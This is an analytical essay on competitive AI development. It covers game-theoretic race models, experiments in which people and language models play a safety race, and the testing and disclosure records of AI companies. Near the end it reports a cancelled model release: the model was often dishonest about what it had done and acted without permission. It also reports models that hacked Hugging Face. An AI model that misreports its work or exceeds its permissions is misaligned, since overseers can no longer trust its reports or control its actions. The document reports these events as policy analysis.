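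Cooperation is possible even in a prisoner's dilemma if the players meet repeatedly. Abraham and colleagues let the two countries choose again each round and earn returns until AGI arrives. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever accelerates. In an example using the payoffs in the first table, each round without AGI brings a country 2 if both hold back, 3 if it accelerates alone and 1 if both accelerate. The threat deters acceleration if the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below 50%, and fails if it is higher, because a country that expects the race to end soon has little to fear from later punishment. Agreements are therefore easiest to keep while AGI seems far away, but governments are also least likely to see a need for them then.

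### More rivals, and rivals who know more

In the RAND model, danger comes from a yes-or-no decision to accelerate. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team instead chooses how much safety to give up. Most later models start from this one, which was published in a journal in 2016.

Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability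 affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does.

If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Giving up a little safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The added danger matters to the team only if it would have won anyway, and with n equal teams the chance of that is 1/n. More rivals therefore give each team less reason to be careful, so it chooses less safety.

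The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can tell when cutting corners will help them win. When all capabilities are public, the best team always wins, and it chooses the highest level of safety at which the second team cannot gain by taking more risk. That level is the gap between the two teams divided by the enmity, e. With full enmity and a gap of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. It would be perfectly safe if the gap were 1 or more, but close races are common and the leader knows when it is in one.

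However, extra rivals can make the race safer when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. When capability and enmity both matter little, full public information can also be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

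Adding a team in this model also adds skill and effort. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, isolate the effect of competition by dividing a fixed pool of resources among firms, each of which splits its share between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, they put more of it into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in doom when it arrives. They also find a critical market size. Firms below it expect to benefit from reaching AGI, while firms above it race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. They conclude that mergers, limits on resources or a cautious public developer can therefore help in some markets but not in all.

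### Unequal rivals and the cost of catastrophe

In the 2013 model, no outcome is worse than a rival's victory for a team at full enmity, so that team fears a disaster no more than it fears losing. Roussel and colleagues drop that limit and ask when a country would choose to pause. Their model has two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, and five variables.

| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
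| Δ | The frontrunner's advantage in capability | 0 for equal rivals, with no upper limit |
| W | The winner's advantage | From 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (winner takes all) |
| C | The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, where a safe win is worth 1 | Can be far above 1 |
| σ | Uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence | Above 0; a low value means that the stronger side almost always wins |
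| s | Safety level | 1 for a country that pauses, 0.85 for one that races |

If both countries make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718, and the laggard wins with probability 1 − P. A country that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. A country's expected payoff is

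(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance of losing) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

where s is its own safety level and s′ is its rival's. Only the winner's safety level affects the chance of catastrophe, but both countries suffer if one happens.

Comparing the payoffs from pausing and racing gives two thresholds for C. For a country whose chance of winning is P when both make the same choice, these are:

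- If the rival pauses, pause when C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1.
- If the rival races, pause when C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

If equal rivals compete in a winner-takes-all race with moderate uncertainty (P = 0.5, W = 1, σ = 0.2), then B is 0.15/0.2 = 0.75, and racing against a pausing rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 68%. The first threshold is (1/0.15) × 0.528 × 0.5 − 1, or about 0.76, and the second is (0.85/0.15) × 1.117 × 0.5 − 1, or about 2.16. The table shows a country's payoffs when C is below, between and above these thresholds.

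| C | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.35 | Both race |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.28 | A mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 | −0.03 | Each pauses, even alone |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is a trust game. In the third row, pausing is the dominant strategy, which cannot happen in the RAND model. It happens here because a country that pauses can still win, and its win would be safe. Pausing unilaterally therefore reduces the danger rather than just letting a rival win.

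In a winner-takes-all race, a safe defeat is worth 0 and a safe victory 1, so C measures how much worse catastrophe is than total defeat. Someone who puts C below 0.76 must think that losing control of AI is hardly worse than submitting to the rival. If catastrophe means extinction, few people would believe that on reflection. But the 15% risk that a racing country accepts is based on surveys that asked about a broader range of disasters, some of them survivable, and the average C for those disasters could be much lower.

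The thresholds also depend heavily on other assumptions. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, a mutual pause becomes stable at a cost of 0.23, and each country pauses alone at 1.22. If uncertainty instead falls to 0.1, the thresholds rise to 1.59 and 8.86, because a little extra speed nearly decides the race. Evidence that superintelligence is definitely achievable could therefore make a pause harder to agree on, even if it also made people more afraid.

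When one country is ahead, the laggard may be the only one to race. With an advantage of 0.2, for example, the frontrunner has a 73% chance of winning if both make the same choice. If C is between about 0.70 and 1.57, the frontrunner pauses even though it knows the laggard will race. It accepts a lower chance of winning, 56%, in return for less danger. The laggard races because this raises its chance from 27% to 44%. Roussel and colleagues call this world "Subversion".

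In this case, the frontrunner's pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 6.6%, because catastrophe can now happen only if the laggard wins. Above 1.57, the laggard pauses too. The reduction contradicts the claim that stopping alone protects little, but it depends on the model's generous assumptions that a country that pauses becomes completely safe and can still win the race. If a pause left some danger in place, or put the frontrunner permanently behind, pausing would be less attractive than it is in the model.

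### When the catastrophe drops out of the calculation

If danger can persuade a country to pause, one might expect enough danger to stop any race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it can have no effect at all. Two players are deciding whether to deploy an AGI that is worth V if it works, which it does with probability π. If it fails, both players lose D. Deployment costs I, and the player who does not deploy gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are:

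- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out when the player compares the two. The player therefore deploys first whenever V is greater than I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large D is. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", in which players deploy AGI although they expect to be worse off than if nobody had.

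Suppose a player gives up 1 unit of value to deploy AGI, and deployment works half the time and leaves the follower with nothing. If ruin means a loss of 10, players deploy once AGI is worth more than 2, even though deployment is worthwhile only above 12. If ruin means a loss of 100, they still deploy above 2, but deployment is worthwhile only above 102.

The cancellation is correct, but it assumes that the rival will deploy. The follower's payoff is what a player gets if it waits while the other deploys immediately, with the same chance of ruin. The comparison leaves out the outcome in which neither deploys. The RAND tables give the same result in the column where the rival accelerates: accelerating gains a country 2 whether the shared cost is 1 or 3. Tan describes the RAND model as a game about whether to start racing, and the newer model as a game about what to do once the race is under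 way. The danger drops out of the decision only for a player convinced that its rival will go ahead anyway, which was the first step of the argument against pausing alone.

The model becomes more troubling when each player thinks it is the safer one. Leading then has an extra benefit, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals D × (π for itself − π for its rival), where D is the loss from ruin and π is the chance of success. If a developer gives itself a 60% chance of success and its rival 50%, and D is 10, the premium is 1. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the developer would rather deploy a commercially worthless AGI than let its rival go first. This incentive grows with the developer's fear of catastrophe, so sincere fear of AI could speed up the race.

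Tan considers two remedies. The first would guarantee the follower a share of the prize. In the example with equal chances of success and a ruin cost of 10, a share of about 45% would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both players together. The second is a deposit that the leader forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of ruin, and Tan concedes that nobody could pay that if ruin were global. Smaller deposits would still help with smaller disasters.

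### Rivals who can respond to each other

Real companies do not choose once and then wait for the result. They watch one another and can change course. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 for a pause to 1 for racing. As before, disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above the safety threshold, which rises at a rate g between 0 and 1. Two firms that start on the threshold and both develop at speed g stay exactly on it and run no risk, which is pacing in its purest form. Each firm's profit is

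e^(αA − βA′)

where A is its own capability and A′ its rival's, and α is greater than β. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. The firms care about nothing else, so the model does not depend on their having a conscience.

The danger can grow as the firms move further above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an *effective hazard*, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing the same value as the real, changing rate does. Two cutoffs then determine what the firms do.

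- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

A firm that races gains 1 − g more capability per unit of time than one that paces. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), so pacing together is better only if the hazard is greater than that. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up (1 − g)α in growth, so it slows down only if the hazard is even greater. The table gives these cutoffs when α is 2 and β is 1.

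| Speed of safety progress, g | Only racing below | Both possible | Only pacing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 |

Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because firms that slow to its pace give up less growth. But at g = 0.9 and a hazard of 0.15, two firms could still race even though both would be better off if both kept to that pace.

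The middle range shows most clearly why one company may refuse to slow down alone. Fudenberg and Koh set g at 0.5 and the effective hazard at 0.9. A firm on the safety threshold has a small lead over a rival who always races. If the leader races too, it earns 0.3448 for each unit of its present rate of profit. If it paces until the rival catches up and then races again, it earns 0.3396, because it gains only a short period of safety before ending up in the same race without its lead. It would therefore rather not slow down. But if the rival also began to pace on catching up, the same slowdown would earn the leader about 0.370, and it would prefer to slow down.

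The leader loses only 1.5% if the slowdown fails and gains about 7% if the rival responds well. A leader that saw even a one-in-four chance of a good response would gain on average by trying. These percentages depend on the chosen numbers and on a small lead, and a real company could lose much more. Still, to justify refusing, the firm would have to be confident that its rival will not respond.

Restraint is harder when firms can hide their progress, because one could race in secret, using its new models only internally, and build up a lead before its rival noticed. Suppose that both firms promise to pace, and to race forever if they find that the other has cheated. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, and a discount rate of 3 as in the example of the failed slowdown, the promise holds only if firms discover each other's progress within about 0.61 units of time, where one unit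 is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09 units. The promise always fails at hazards below 0.5 and always holds at 1.0 or above, regardless of how quickly firms discover cheating. An outside evaluator who reported on unreleased models would help by revealing cheating sooner.

This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, in which knowing about rivals raises the risk. In that older model, teams choose their safety level only once, so they can use what they know to decide when to cut corners but can't respond to one another. When firms can respond, knowing about rivals also lets them reward restraint and punish cheating. The newer assumption that firms can respond is closer to how AI companies behave, but the older result suggests that information can still raise the risk if it arrives too late for anyone to react.

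### How much of the racing is for the prize

A company may race because the winner takes the market, or because others will bear most of the harm if something goes wrong. Gan separates these motives in a mathematical model where each of N companies decides what share of its computing power to use for research that makes AI models more capable. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company wipes out the value of all of them.

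Gan's central idea is a *hurdle*, the amount by which one more month of delay must lower the total hazard before a company accepts it. If a common rule sets the same research share for everyone, the hurdle is r, the monthly rate at which companies discount the future. For a company in a race it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π now stands for the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the hurdle is 8.3% a month, or 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this. Another 0.5 points come from each company counting only its own third of the danger, and 7.5 points come from the prize.

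In Gan's scenario, the three companies put half of their computing power into research, and the race takes the same 18 months as before, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint profit would extend the race to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If one company alone adopted the slow pace, its rivals would also slow down, reducing research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the common rule achieves. In this model, a unilateral slowdown therefore makes everyone safer but leaves most of the danger in place.

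| Racing companies | Computing power used for capability research | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The model also applies to the argument that safeguards make a pause unnecessary. If every company raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the companies would trade some of the added safety for speed. Capabilities research would rise to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. The same safety effort under a common rule on speed would reduce it to 4%.

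Publishing every advance immediately would, in theory, work as well as a common rule, because no company could get ahead. But companies publish late and leave things out, and publication would also help foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

Gan assumed that racing companies use half of their computing power for research, and he set κ, the strength of the prize's pull on companies, to the value that produces this rather than measuring it. The prize's large role therefore partly reflects whatever share of the assumed speed the other motives cannot explain. Its role is smaller if AI is less dangerous. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule when racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 69% when it carries a 25% chance. If each company is first made to count all the danger it adds, removing the prize accounts for only 39% and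 20% of the gap, respectively. If the whole process takes less than about 13 months, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race.

### Where the assumptions matter most

Most of these models have two players. Roussel and colleagues justify this by the concentration of computing power and talent in two countries, but a pause among companies would involve several firms. The more rivals a company has, the more confident it must be that each one will pause. For example, if a company with one rival needed to be 71% sure that the rival would pause, a company with four would need to be about 92% sure of each, assuming that they decide independently and that any one of them could spoil the pause. Roussel and colleagues also expect extra players to make a stable moratorium less likely.

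In the models, each player is rational and has a single aim. Governments do not fit this description, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. An American administration also competes with the other party in a presidential election every four years, and may prefer growth before the vote to safety after it. A company's chief executive, investors and safety researchers also want somewhat different things. These mixed aims do not necessarily make racing more likely. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can choose restraint even though they care only about their own profits, and people who also cared what happened to everyone else would choose it more readily.

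The most doubtful assumption is that the players agree about the risk. Governments act on the danger they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived danger is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the international AI summits of 2023 and 2024. These show that more people are worried, but not how much a government would give up because of that worry. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games and similarly finds that cumulative risks, including misuse and misalignment, could create the conditions for cooperation. Such cooperation would also require both sides to recognise the risks.

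Disagreement about the risk can prevent a mutual pause even when one side is very afraid. In the LessWrong model, if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust game at a 10% chance of doom. If one country puts the chance at 20% and the other at 5%, the first would keep a mutual pause, but the second would build regardless of what the first did. The first country can work this out, and its best response to a rival that is certain to build is to build too. Both therefore race, although the first believes that racing is a terrible mistake. Raising the first country's estimate to 50% would not change this. A pause becomes possible only if the second country's estimate rises above 10%.

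## Does competition erode safety? Experiments and company conduct

The models predict that rivals will sometimes trade safety for speed. Whether real people and companies do so is an empirical question, and people in the industry give opposite answers.

In a *race to the bottom*, rivals cut safety work because each fears that the others will overtake it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes how this happens. One company shortens its tests to release sooner, which improves its position and worsens everyone else's. The others then shorten theirs to keep up. They all end up doing less safety work than they would have liked, and their competitive positions are roughly the same as before. In a *race to the top*, rivals copy one another's safety practices because staff, customers or regulators reward them. Amodei, who often uses the phrase "race to the top", says he does not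 mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

The race to the bottom and the race to the top are both claims about causes, so a company's safety record alone can't establish either. In a race to the bottom, competition leads a company to do less safety work than it otherwise would. Strong evidence would be testing times that fell whenever a rival's release was close and recovered when the pressure eased. In a race to the top, a company adopts a practice after a rival does, before any law requires it, because it is losing recruits, customers or goodwill without it. Companies do not publish the records that would settle either question. Both claims could also be true of different practices.

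### People in a race for small prizes

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han paired people online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff. Players got 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6.

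From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected each person's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict their choices. Neither prediction held among the 338 participants analysed. The table shows their choices alongside a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race, the average length under the rules.

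| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Units each if both always choose Safe | Units each if both always choose Unsafe | Units for one Unsafe choice against a rival who always chooses Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

Against a careful rival, one Unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize, and it carried little risk even in the 90% group. Much of the Unsafe play may therefore have been a sensible response to a prize that went to whoever was slightly ahead. In the 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing the earlier results, two reckless players earned slightly more than two careful ones, so there was hardly a dilemma.

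They then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that people made after the first round. The clearest was that people followed their rivals. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if their rival had chosen Unsafe, enough to turn a 50% chance into 65%. However, some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. In an analysis that allowed for this, the same 50% rose only to 57%, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

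The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, by contrast, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these patterns establishes that one round's choice caused the next.

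The experiment also has no group that played without a rival, so it can suggest how people react to a competitor's behaviour but can't measure how much more risk they take because of competition. It leaves out most of what is distinctive about AI companies. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe would mostly hurt other people, which should make a real company less careful than these players. On the other hand, a real company has safety staff who can object, customers who can leave and a long-term reputation to protect. It's hard to say which of these differences matters more.

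### Language models in the same race

In August, a larger team that included Fernández Domingos and Han gave the game to AI models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares 60 records of play from each of seven models with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%.

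The factor that best predicted players' choices also varied. It was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk for two of the Gemini models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

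Some of the models probably did not understand the game. In a detailed check, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17%. Retelling the same game as a different story changed how often it chose Unsafe by up to 34 percentage points. This would be a concern for a company that let a model advise it on release dates. But the study adds very little evidence about how companies behave under competition, since the choice of model and the wording of the prompt mattered at least as much as the state of the race.

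### Shorter tests and missing reports

The best-known evidence of a race to the bottom comes from OpenAI's testing times. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models. The story relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers spent six months on GPT-4 but had days for its successor o3. Sources said the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

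This comes close to a race to the bottom, because it includes both a cut in testing and a motive for it. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could explain part of the change, since a company can quickly rerun tests it has already built, but it does not explain why people involved described the tests as less thorough. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had run some of its most demanding checks only on older, weaker models. In these checks, testers train a model further to see whether it could help with biological weapons.

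At about the same time, Google and OpenAI released models without safety reports. In late March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without the report that normally describes a model's safety tests. Fortune (2025) noted that Google had promised the White House in July 2023 to publish such reports for major new models, and had made a similar commitment at an international summit in 2024. Google published a report some weeks later, but critics said it lacked detail. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

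Such lapses became a legal matter when California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first dispute came within weeks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, part of OpenAI's effort to regain the lead in AI coding. It was the first model the company had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and that the company had not applied them.

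OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. A company in less of a hurry could have clarified the wording before the release. In September the Midas Project complained again, claiming that OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including assessments of loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). These are accusations by a campaigning group, not findings by a court or regulator.

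Other developers disclose even less. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies had published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by the day of launch. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of 30 leading AI agents from various countries came with safety documentation of their own. Low disclosure is a problem, but it is poor evidence of a race to the bottom unless the companies used to disclose more. They may also have run tests without publishing the results.

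### Looser promises

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached specified danger levels. Some of the new wording makes a company's duties depend on what its competitors do. The reviewers examined OpenAI's framework from April 2025 and the other three companies' frameworks from April 2026, although Anthropic had already removed its pledge in February 2026.

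Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason to be cautious about the grades, which depend on the reviewers' judgment, but the changes in wording are documented.

But a weaker promise does not necessarily mean weaker safety work. Anthropic kept its biological-weapons safeguards after it dropped its promise to pause, and no company on the list had ever carried out a long pause under the old wording. The index also does not show a general decline in conduct. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the six months before July, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

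### Practices that have spread

Supporters of the race to the top usually begin with the safety frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted within months of Anthropic's. Copying is a natural explanation, but governments were also pressing companies to adopt such frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that only three of the sixteen had already published detailed ones. METR later counted twelve in total, so three quarters of the frameworks appeared after governments had asked for them.

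METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories of the Seoul commitments that have published no framework, including Mistral, Minimax and Zhipu. If rivals' good examples influenced companies as strongly as Amodei believes, there would probably be fewer holdouts after so long, unless the holdouts compete for different staff and customers.

Filters against biological weapons are a better case, because they cost money to run and sometimes block harmless questions. Anthropic says that some other companies have adopted classifiers like the ones it introduced in May 2025. The August 2025 framework from xAI, which the index otherwise gives a failing grade, restricts detailed help at five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon. But OpenAI introduced a monitor for biological and chemical threats with o3 in April 2025, a month before Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections,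 so not every company was following Anthropic's lead.

Testers also had only days with o3, so OpenAI cut testing short and added a filter to the same model, under the same competitive pressure. A filter can run after a model goes on sale and need not delay it, whereas each extra week of testing gives a rival another week to release first. Competition may therefore harm safety work that takes time much more than work that mainly takes money. A pause is the extreme case of work that takes time. This idea explains missing safety reports less well, since a report takes far less effort than the tests it describes.

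Outside testing has also become more common. OpenAI says it gives independent groups early versions of its models, some with fewer safeguards so that testers can see what the models are capable of. The weakness is again the timing. According to the index, OpenAI completed its outside testing only after a period of broad use within the company, and no other company discloses when its outside testing happens relative to internal use. Testing at that stage is late for dangers that arise inside a company, such as a model sabotaging research.

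### Recruits, customers and the cost of leading

Amodei attributes the spread of good practices mostly to hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that people underestimate these effects because they happen quietly.

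The mechanism is believable because a few hundred researchers can make a large difference to a frontier developer, and many of them care about safety. But Amodei doesn't name any company that changed or any practice it adopted, and he has an obvious interest in believing that his company improves the others. Employers that candidates turned down could confirm his account, or a researcher could check whether companies that lose more candidates to Anthropic adopt its practices sooner, but neither seems to have happened.

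Being ahead gives a developer influence over the field but also speeds the whole field up, which Amodei calls "a real tension". When Anthropic releases a strong model with good safeguards, its rivals could copy the safeguards, but they have much stronger commercial reasons to match the capability. Amodei thinks his company's record justifies the strategy overall, but he doesn't estimate how much it has sped up the field, so readers cannot rule out that the harm exceeds the benefit he claims.

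A leader's influence can also lower standards. One reviewer for the index wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The retreat could have influenced Google DeepMind and Meta, whose current frameworks came out two months later, but not OpenAI, whose clause about competitors was already ten months old.

### Regulation, reputation and liability

Law could explain some of the apparent race to the top. The index reports that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. A company that writes a framework because California requires one would do so whatever its rivals did. Anthropic replies that voluntary policies like its own helped shape those laws. That is probably true, and if so, its example influenced other companies more through legislation than through competition.

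The same law, and not only competition, may explain some of the loosening. Once a published promise is binding, a company has a legal reason to withdraw any promise it might break. SB 53 allows such withdrawals, as Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, pointed out to Nolan. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta revised their frameworks within four months of the law taking effect. None has publicly given the law as its reason, as far as the available evidence shows, and it can't explain OpenAI's earlier change.

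OpenAI's request in August 2026 for a stricter SB 53 is even harder to classify. The company had lobbied against the law a year earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI now wanted the rules to cover models still in training, after two of its own models had hacked Hugging Face without triggering any duty to disclose. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought that the company might sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe, but that stricter rules could also hold back competitors and protect its lead. The request might also reassure regulators and investors after the breach. If the rules are good, the public benefits whatever the company's main motive was.

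Reputation helps explain the clearest recent case of restraint. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal story, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks alone, but more often dishonest about what it had done. It also sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

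This is good evidence against the view that competition always overrides safety. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic risks, because customers would soon have noticed these faults. A business does not want an agent that lies about its work, so safety also helped sales. That may not be true of a model that behaves well for customers but could help someone make a weapon. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes two opposing anonymous comments. One predicts that market pressure will lead firms to release models even when they know that great harm is likely, and the other that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

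Liability also affects safety, so competition alone doesn't explain why companies take too few precautions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that delaying a release for more tests risks losing customers to less cautious companies, and that companies have too little reason to prevent harms that fall on other people or are hard to trace. The second problem would remain even if there were only one AI company. A monopolist would have more time for testing, but it would still save money by skipping precautions that benefit only other people.

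Drug companies also compete hard to be first, yet they rarely compete by cutting safety. Grey and Segerie attribute this to regulators who must approve each drug, large payouts to people injured by drugs, and doctors and patients who prefer proven medicines. AI developers face weaker versions of all three. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes to strengthen liability by requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. Insurers would insist on minimum safeguards, and unlike developers, they would not have to choose between safety research and faster models. This could work for a large cyberattack or a chemical accident, but it would do less for the worst disasters, because no insurer could pay for them and few customers would survive to make a claim.

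## Competitors in different countries: the argument about China

An American law could make every American developer buy insurance or test its models for longer, and none of them would lose ground to another by complying. It could not make a company in Beijing or Hangzhou do the same. Opponents of a pause therefore often turn to China when someone proposes slowing all the American companies at once. Their argument has five steps:

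1. Chinese developers are close behind American ones.
2. They are trying to build the same systems and would not stop if the Americans did.
3. The country that builds those systems first gains a large and lasting advantage.
4. Chinese systems would be less safe, or China would put them to worse uses.
5. So the United States must not slow down alone.

### From a 2024 essay to the policies of 2026

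Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He wrote that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and that China was still in the race. He also wanted the United States to build a healthy lead for safety reasons, so that it could "cash in" some of it for extra alignment work at the most dangerous stage.

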